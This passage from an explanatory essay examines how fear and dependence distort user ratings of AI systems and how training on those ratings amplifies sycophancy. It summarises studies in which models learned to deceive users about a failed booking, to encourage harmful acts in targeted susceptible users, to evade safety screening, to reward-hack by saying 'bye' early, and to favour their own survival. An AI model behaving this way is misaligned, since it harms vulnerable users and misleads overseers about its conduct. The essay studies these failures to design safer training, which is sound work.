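An evaluator may not need a precise value of f to choose between two systems. If 70% of users privately approve of assistant A, assistant B is better liked only if its f is below one third. An evaluator who is confident that B's f is between 50% and 70% can rank A first. If B's f might be as low as 30%, the ranking is uncertain.

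### What a single rating is worth

A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a signal is if one thing is true than if another is. It is also the odds after seeing the signal divided by the odds before, as Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022) explain for medical data in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*.

Suppose an assistant serves some employees well and others badly, perhaps because it is better at some kinds of work. Privately, 90% of the well-served employees and 30% of the badly served approve of it. The table compares an office where nobody is afraid with one where f is 80%.

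| Signal | Well served | Badly served | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, no fear | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 for "well served" |
| Praise, f = 80% | 98% | 86% | 1.14 to 1 for "well served" |
| Complaint, no fear | 10% | 70% | 7 to 1 for "badly served" |
| Complaint, f = 80% | 2% | 14% | 7 to 1 for "badly served" |

If half the staff are well served, the chance that a given employee is well served rises from 50% to 75% after that employee gives praise when nobody is afraid, but only to 53% when f is 80%. After a complaint, the chance that the employee is badly served rises to about 88% in both cases.

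A complaint remains just as strong a sign of bad service because fear silences the same proportion of critics in both groups. Four out of five critics keep quiet, so complaints fall from 10% to 2% among the well served and from 70% to 14% among the badly served, where they are still seven times as common. The silenced critics give praise instead, and most of them are badly served, so praise becomes almost as common in one group as in the other. Cappelleri and Chambers show the same effect in a hypothetical drug trial, where 80% of patients improve on the drug and 40% improve without it. If a questionnaire misses the same proportion of improved patients in each group but never records an unimproved patient as improved, the measured improvement rate is still twice as high in the drug group.

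If badly served employees are seven times as likely to complain as well-served ones, a complaint is evidence of bad service but not proof. When 95% of employees are well served, a complaint raises the chance that its author is badly served from 5% to only 27%. Fear also makes complaints scarcer. Among 100 employees, half of them well served, an evaluator could expect 40 complaints without fear but only 8 with it, though each complaint would be equally informative.

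### Who stops complaining

The ratio of 7 to 1 holds only if fear is equally common among well-served and badly served users. Suppose fear is more common among the badly served, so that f is 95% for them and 80% for the well served. Then 3.5% of badly served users and 2% of well-served users complain, and the ratio drops to 1.75 to 1. If f rose above about 97% for the badly served, a complaint would be a sign of good service.

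*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models how people under a government, an employer or an online platform decide how strongly to criticise it. If mild and harsh criticism bring the same punishment, the people who speak out fully are those who are bold and very discontented. If harsher criticism is punished more harshly and is easier to notice, moderately unhappy people may speak freely while the most discontented tone down what they say. In one simple case, people whose discontent is up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 express all of it, and everyone above that expresses 0.5. A frightened user who gives an AI system three stars may therefore think it deserves one.

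Pressure can also make complaints stronger evidence. In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) model people who take turns publicly endorsing one of two accounts, only one of which earns them a reward. A larger reward makes each endorsement of that account weaker evidence for it. It also makes an endorsement of the other account stronger evidence, because people need better private evidence to give up the reward.

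For example, suppose 30% of badly served users have mild objections and 40% have strong ones, compared with 8% and 2% of well-served users. If fear silences only the mild critics, 40% of badly served users and 2% of well-served users complain, a ratio of 20 to 1.

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) estimated that eBay traders were less likely to leave feedback when mildly dissatisfied than when satisfied, but that very dissatisfied traders were more likely to leave it than mildly dissatisfied ones. However, the worst an eBay seller could do in return was leave a bad rating, and a benefits agency can do much more harm. An evaluator should therefore find out what has happened to people who complained strongly before assuming that the worst-treated users will speak up.

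### False and accidental complaints

Complaints also lose value when satisfied users make them. Employees who worry that an assistant will replace them may criticise it even if it works well. If f is 80% and 5% of those who privately approve complain anyway, the ratio falls from 7:1 to about 2.4:1.

The evaluator could ask everyone who complains for an example and check it. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025) show in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* that following up on only one of two possible answers can turn two-way errors into one-way errors, but that replacing the original answers with the checked ones doesn't remove the bias. In the office, false praise would remain after the evaluator threw out the false complaints, so stated approval would still need correcting. Asking for examples can also make critics easier to identify, so someone outside the company should collect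 the examples.

Accidental complaints lower the ratio more when users are afraid. If an extra 1% of users in each group press thumbs-down by mistake, complaints come from 3% of the well served and 15% of the badly served when f is 80%, and the ratio falls to 5 to 1. Without fear, it would fall only to about 6.5 to 1, because there would be many more honest complaints.

Medical research has the same problem with rare events. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example in which an event happens to 10% of one group and 5% of another, a ratio of 2. If the records miss a tenth of these events and wrongly add one for 5% of the people who didn't have it, the ratio falls to 1.46. In Cappelleri and Chambers's hypothetical trial, improvement is common, so wrongly counting 5% of the patients who hadn't improved as improved reduces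 the ratio only from 2 to 1.88.

### What silence proves

When f is 80%, a badly served user has an 86% chance of not complaining. Among 20 such users, the chance that none complains is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Among five, it is about 47%, so a manager who hears no complaints from a team of five has learned very little. These figures also assume that people decide independently. Complete silence is more likely if colleagues are waiting for one another to speak first.

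A rough formula called the rule of three shows how much disapproval silence could hide. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) explains that if something never happens in n reports, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than 3/n. If none of 300 users complains, the complaint rate is probably no higher than 1%. But if four out of five critics keep quiet, up to 5% of users may disapprove. The rule is too rough for very small groups. For 20 silent users, an exact calculation allows a complaint rate of up to 14%, so if the same share of critics keep quiet, as many as 70% of the group may disapprove.

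Sometimes there are no complaints because nobody could make one. Basiri and Brunsdon give the example of insurance records, which contain no burglaries of uninsured homes and so might make poor areas look safe. A company that has turned off feedback will likewise receive no complaints. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who read that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

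The fact that an employer has never punished a critic doesn't prove that its staff are unafraid. In Daymude and colleagues' model, if an authority tolerates no criticism, notices all of it and credibly threatens a severe enough punishment, nobody speaks, so the authority never has to punish anyone.

Silence is still useful information if the evaluator records it. Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay. About 99% of buyers' ratings were positive, but about a third of buyers left none. By comparing how often buyers and sellers commented, in what order and how often they stayed silent, the researchers estimated that only 79% of buyers were satisfied. They assumed that unhappy traders keep quiet rather than give false praise, so their method would miss employees who give five stars out of fear. Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of sales without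 feedback alongside each trader's ratings.

### Reporting the results

Evaluators should report results separately for users who differ in how much they depend on the system and how easily they could stop using it. The table shows how this might look for an assistant with 1,050 users.

| Group | Replies | Stated approval | Plausible f | Private approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can easily do without it | 300 of 350 | 73% | 0–10% | 70–73% |
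| Need it but could switch | 250 of 350 | 76% | 10–40% | 60–73% |
| Need it and can't switch | 200 of 350 | 80% | 40–70% | 33–67% |

Stated approval is highest in the group with the least freedom to leave, which may also be the group that likes the assistant least. An employer who wants an overall estimate should average the ranges in the last column, weighted by the number of replies. This gives private approval of 57% to 71% among those who replied, compared with stated approval of 76%.

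Combining the groups first and then applying one average value of f would be a mistake. Suppose 500 employees are free to stop using an assistant, 80% of them like it, and nobody pretends, so f is 0. Another 500 have to use it, only 20% like it, and f is 75%. Stated approval is 80% in both groups. Applying the average f of 37.5% to the combined result gives private approval of 68%, when the true figure is 50%. The simple average is too low because 400 of the 500 people who dislike the assistant are in the group where f is 75%.

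Standard statistical checks may not reveal that groups differ in this way. In *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, Hatz and Randahl (2024) simulated list experiments with 2,000 respondents in two groups. When the groups misreported in opposite directions, their errors partly cancelled out, so the topic looked less sensitive than it was. One common test reliably detected this pattern once the second group made up about a quarter of the sample. But it could not detect a mix of people who had something to hide and people who didn't, which is probably more common among users of AI systems.

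Hatz and Randahl advise researchers to decide in advance which groups are likely to differ, and why. An evaluator should also fix the range for f and the dates of the ratings in advance. Small groups give imprecise estimates, so the evaluator may have to report a wide range or run a larger survey. The evaluator should list complaints in a separate column, by group, and note how many they checked. Subtracting complaints from praise would hide one well-supported complaint from a frightened group among dozens of ratings that mean very little.

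### Why the formula leaves out adapted approval

Employees whose approval has adapted do privately approve of the assistant, so they count towards a. An evaluator could estimate the share of users who had adapted and use it in place of f in the formula. But the result would be a guess at what people would think if they had other options, rather than a measure of what they privately think now.

Adaptation can also make complaints weaker evidence that users don't benefit, even in a secret ballot. In the earlier example of two offices, complaints came from 40 people who didn't benefit and 10 who did in the office where employees could choose their software, a ratio of 4 to 1. In the office where they had no alternative, the ratio was only 2 to 1 (10 people against 5), because adaptation had removed three quarters of the complaints from people who didn't benefit but only half of those from people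 who did.

An evaluator who suspects adaptation should therefore report the range for private approval and the results of a trial that offers users a real alternative as separate figures.

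## Training on approval from dependent users

When a developer trains a system on user ratings, the next version does more of whatever users rated highly, and users who can't leave have to use that version.

### How a system can gain approval without serving users better

Stated approval can rise because more users like a system or because more of those who dislike it pretend to like it. A reward model trained on the ratings can't distinguish the two.

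A system can gain approval by discouraging criticism, making itself harder to replace or increasing users' attachment to it. A companion app might act hurt when a user complains. An office assistant might store a team's notes in a format no other software can search. A chatbot might tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them.

Suppose the companion app answers half of all complaints with a plain correction and the other half by sounding wounded. If users feel guilty and give higher ratings after the wounded replies, training will make those replies more common, even if neither the developer nor the model intends it.

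A thumbs-up given ten seconds after an answer can't reflect a dependence that takes months to form, so training on immediate ratings mostly rewards quick effects such as flattery and false reassurance. Slow effects matter more if the developer rewards the model for keeping users, or tests several versions for months and keeps the one with the best ratings. A version that made people more attached would have an advantage in such a test. Researchers have much better evidence about the quick effects than the slow ones.

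### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all cases. The researchers repeated four steps:

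1. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model produced their ratings.
2. The researchers picked out the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
3. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the best conversations and fewer like those in the worst. They used an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single ratings, not pairs of answers.
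4. They started again with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | Example of what the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage a chef who had overdosed on heroin to take some before a critic's visit |
| Making a booking | Not mentioning an error | Tell a couple it had booked their anniversary dinner when the booking tool had failed |
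| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Tell a transplant patient that skipping one dose of medication would hardly matter |
| Political questions | Agreement | Praise political violence to a user who seemed to favour it |

The third setting comes closest to giving the model an incentive to make users dependent. The simulated users were undecided about taking a risk, and those who took it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model could therefore raise its later ratings by changing what users did, and it learned to leave out the dangers. A system could also raise its ratings by making users more reliant on it.

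Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model also saw a note about each user's history, like the memory in a commercial chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. In one test, a chef said he had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the note described him as independent, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model told him his wife should be more submissive. In other tests, in which half of the users were susceptible, the model could identify them from small differences in their messages, though sometimes less reliably.

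What happens to 2% of users would barely change an average rating. A model could treat users differently based on a note that they live alone or have no other way to do their job.

The researchers tried two safeguards during training. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped falsely claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice. Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little or no change in the harmful models. The model that targeted only 2% of users scored the same as before training.

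Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so their study can't show how common such users are. It is strong evidence of what training does when they exist. None of the simulated users feared the system, so nobody has yet tested whether a model would learn to make the consequences of criticism worse for users.

### What happened when companies trained on real reactions

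Meta's experiment with the heart-shaped Love reaction involved real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot replies to predict which would receive a heart. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 (1 would be perfect) with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. They suggest using such scores, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less.

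The correlation shows that the reward model predicted hearts well. It would have done just as well if users had given some of them out of fear, because a model can predict insincere reactions as accurately as sincere ones.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried alongside helpfulness and safety. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

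| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. With the highest weight, it sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

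Cutting conversations short is unlikely to make people dependent. Training strengthened this habit because it happened to coincide with hearts, but a different signal might have strengthened one that kept people talking. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where attached users are probably common. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, which doesn't show whether those users got better support.

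GPT-4o's flattery of users after an April 2025 update is harder to trace to one cause. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and it had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

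### How training enlarges a bias in the ratings

A modest bias in the ratings can become a large one in the model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this with a standard idealised description of the training step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the earlier shift rota example, fear of management turned a 60–40 preference for the critical answer into a 70–30 vote for the flattering one. Suppose the original model gives each answer half the time. If β is 3, the trained model gives the flattering answer 93% of the time. With honest votes, it would do so 23% of the time.

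Shapira and colleagues also checked publicly released reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several new replies. Agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

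They suspect the bias is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that match it. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, it is a particular problem for user ratings, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

A comparison also doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model that gave good answers mentioning "AI" and poor answers that didn't. Another model, standing in for human raters, chose the good ones. Training on those choices raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. In related tests, selecting the highest-reward answers also increased brand promotion and statements favouring the model's own survival. Mixing such comparisons into ordinary data produced the effect even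 when they made up 5% of the total. Two of three reward models designed to resist reward hacking slowed the effect, but the answers then improved less.

Training could teach a system to encourage dependence in this way. Suppose an assistant's most helpful answers often end by advising users to check with it before they ask a colleague. Users choose those answers because they are helpful, but training on their choices also reinforces the closing advice. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

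Commercial reward models may be less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, meaning ones that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For each prompt, they collected 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large sets.

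The share of disempowering replies among those the preference model selected neither rose nor fell much as it was given more replies to choose from. A rise would have meant that it favoured them. This is better than users' own ratings would suggest, since users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. But less disempowering replies were often available and the preference model didn't reliably select them, so training on it would do little to reduce disempowerment. The prompts were artificial, and the model used to classify replies sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently.

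### Leaving out or discounting praise from dependent users

If a developer leaves out ratings from people who can't safely criticise an AI system, the system can get worse for those people. Suppose a benefits agency asks 1,000 claimants whether they prefer short answers or step-by-step explanations from its assistant. Of the 800 who could get advice elsewhere, 360 prefer explanations, as do 180 of the 200 who rely on the assistant. Explanations win by 540 to 460. If the agency leaves out the 200 dependent claimants, short answers win by 440 to 360, and the assistant is trained to answer in a way that most of those 200 don't want.

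Other people's ratings are a poor substitute for those of dependent users. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily reliant users who consult Claude about medical, legal and parenting problems, and some who ask whether to shower or eat first. A developer who discards these users' ratings may have almost no other evidence about how to answer such questions well.

If training leaves out only dependent users' thumbs-up ratings, the model would learn what these users dislike but not what they like. It might become evasive with them, since a vague answer gives people less to complain about.

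Giving their praise less weight is less drastic. The weight could reasonably be proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With the figures in the last section, a thumbs-up from an office where 80% of critics pretend would then count about an eighth as much as one from an office without fear. But any reduction in weight also gives the group less influence. In the benefits example, halving the weight of the dependent claimants' choices produces a tie, and reducing it further makes short answers win.

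Claimants have no obvious reason to lie about the length of an answer, but they might praise one that defends the agency's decision. So the developer could discount only the ratings that someone in power would care about. It could also set the dependent users' share of the training data in advance, and make up for the discounted praise with private interviews and complaints that have been checked.

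Both remedies require the developer to know who is dependent, which is sensitive information. The developer should keep the dependence label with the rating and never give it to the model during a conversation, because Williams and colleagues' model used that kind of clue to single out susceptible users.

### Correcting the training for false ratings

Developers can also keep all the ratings and change the calculation. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for comparisons in which some people's choices end up the wrong way round. Let L(A, B) be the usual training penalty when someone chooses A over B. If every choice has the same known probability ε of being reversed, the corrected penalty is

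[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over many choices, the corrected penalty equals the penalty that honest choices would have produced. Chowdhury and colleagues designed the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it works for reward models too. It requires ε, the share of choices that are reversed, to be below 50%. Their upper limit on the resulting error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), so it is 2.5 times as large when ε is 30% as when no choices are reversed.

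The rota example shows what goes wrong when pressure causes the errors. Privately, 40 of the 100 employees prefer the flattering answer. Suppose 30% of each side misclick. The flattering answer then gets 46 votes, 28 from its supporters and 18 from people who meant to choose the other answer. With ε set to 30%, the correction brings the count back to 40.

Now suppose nobody misclicks, but 30 employees choose the flattering answer out of fear, so it gets 70 votes. The error rate is again 30%, but the same correction turns 70 votes into 100. The developer would conclude that everyone prefers the flattering answer, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected vote.

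A correction for fear has to work in one direction only. Suppose a share f of dissatisfied users press thumbs-up and satisfied users never press thumbs-down. The reasoning behind Chowdhury and colleagues' formula then leaves the penalty for a thumbs-up unchanged and replaces the penalty for a thumbs-down with

[L(down) − f L(up)] / (1 − f).

If f is 80%, each thumbs-down counts five times and cancels four thumbs-ups, because each user who complains represents four others who were afraid to. This weighting keeps dependent users in the data, but it assumes that silent critics dislike the same answers as outspoken ones. If only people with secure jobs complain, the model will learn only what annoys them. A malicious or accidental thumbs-down also counts five times.

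The value of f will differ between users and between questions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate probability of error for each comparison. If the estimate is 50%, the comparison has no effect on training, and above 50% it counts in the opposite direction. They base the estimates on features such as answer length and how hard the text is to predict, which may help to spot tired annotators. To detect fear, a developer would have to add facts about the user, such as whether a manager can read the rating. A bad estimate could then make a dependent user's sincere rating count in the opposite direction without the user finding out.

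Knowing the exact rate of false labels doesn't fully undo their effect on training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on data with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed with a model trained on clean labels. On a scale where 50% means a draw, ordinary training averaged 40.7%, and Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, given the true error rate, averaged 45.3%. A method that weighted each comparison by its estimated reliability scored 53% to 55%. This result is encouraging for careless errors, but a method that estimates reliability from the ratings alone may give frightened users' false answers too much weight, because those answers agree with one another.

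It also matters which comparisons people get wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing the comparisons with the clearest winners left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Fear may well affect close comparisons most, since in Kuran's theory people find a small departure from their real opinion easier to tolerate than a large one.

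A developer might not notice this. In another of Wu's tests, reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered one reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. If frightened users also supply the ratings that the developer uses to check the reward model, its accuracy could look excellent.

### Using complaints to start a review

OpenAI remarked after the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. With the user's permission, a developer can have someone read the conversation, work out what went wrong and write a better answer, then train on that answer rather than directly on the complaint. If five blind employees can't use an assistant with their screen readers, one confirmed complaint is enough reason to fix the problem for all of them, however many colleagues gave the assistant five stars.

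The reviewer should see everything the system did, including failed bookings and other errors that the user couldn't see. Some of the worst replies in Williams and colleagues' study looked helpful to the user. Automated reviewers can sort the complaints, but in that study they often missed subtler manipulation.

The main drawback for dependent users is that someone still has to complain first. Complaining is easier when the reviewer comes from outside the employer or agency that the user fears. But if everyone in a group is too frightened to speak, the developer has to look for faults itself, for example by sending in testers who pose as claimants.

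### Rewarding outcomes instead of ratings

In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, training on simulated hindsight made a chatbot more honest. Sharma and colleagues also want training to account for long-term outcomes. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

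Training on users' later satisfaction should discourage advice that people come to regret, but it could strengthen the incentive to create dependence. A user who loses touch with friends or forgets how to do a task may be more satisfied with the system next year than today, because they have less to compare it with. Dependence can also raise retention, yet Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

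A developer would do better to reward outcomes that dependence doesn't improve, such as whether an agency paid a valid claim on time or whether an employee could finish a report while the AI system was down. Measuring these outcomes means following people after the conversation ends, which those with the least power would find hardest to refuse.

Dependent users may also have bad outcomes that the system didn't cause. If an agency rejects most claims from people without a permanent address, a model trained to maximise successful claims might learn to discourage them from applying. To avoid this, the developer could randomly give similar claimants different answers and reward the answers that left them better off. The developer should count claimants who gave up as failures.

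### Training to written standards

Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for supervision based on explicit rules, because these need not inherit the biases of human raters. They also show how to add a rule to an existing reward:

corrected reward = r − λA.

A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. If agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections, λ is 1. A similar penalty could apply when a companion app discourages someone from seeing friends.

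In either case, the developer needs software that reliably detects the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as the booking assistant switched from false claims to subtle discouragement. They haven't tested their version of the penalty in full training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

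A standard on reliance also has to say which kinds are acceptable. Sharma and colleagues' framework is a useful start because it does not treat every lost skill as harm. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost any control over their life. Reliance becomes a problem when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. By this test, the blind translator's use of an assistant is acceptable, but the trainee accountant's may not be, because someone who can't prepare accounts unaided can't tell whether the assistant's are right.

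Rules written by people who have never needed the system can also hurt dependent users. For example, a chatbot that keeps telling a widower to call a friend doesn't help him if his friends have died. Sharma and colleagues add that for users in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before encouraging independence. People who depend on a system should therefore help write the standard, with the same protections against pressure that they would need when answering a survey.

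Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes examples generated from a written specification or constitution. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before launching the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI then promised to add such tests and to block a launch over problems such as deception or a model's personality, even when user ratings looked good. It also acknowledged that many people now depend on ChatGPT for personal advice. These commitments deal with users who sincerely like bad answers, but OpenAI did not discuss users who press thumbs-up because they are afraid not to in either of its two statements.

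That gap matters most for products such as Microsoft's workplace assistant, where employers can read the same feedback that the developer uses. A developer could exclude from training any praise that an employer can trace to a named person. Staff could still report faults through a channel the employer can't see, so the developer would lose some praise but keep the information it needs to fix the product.
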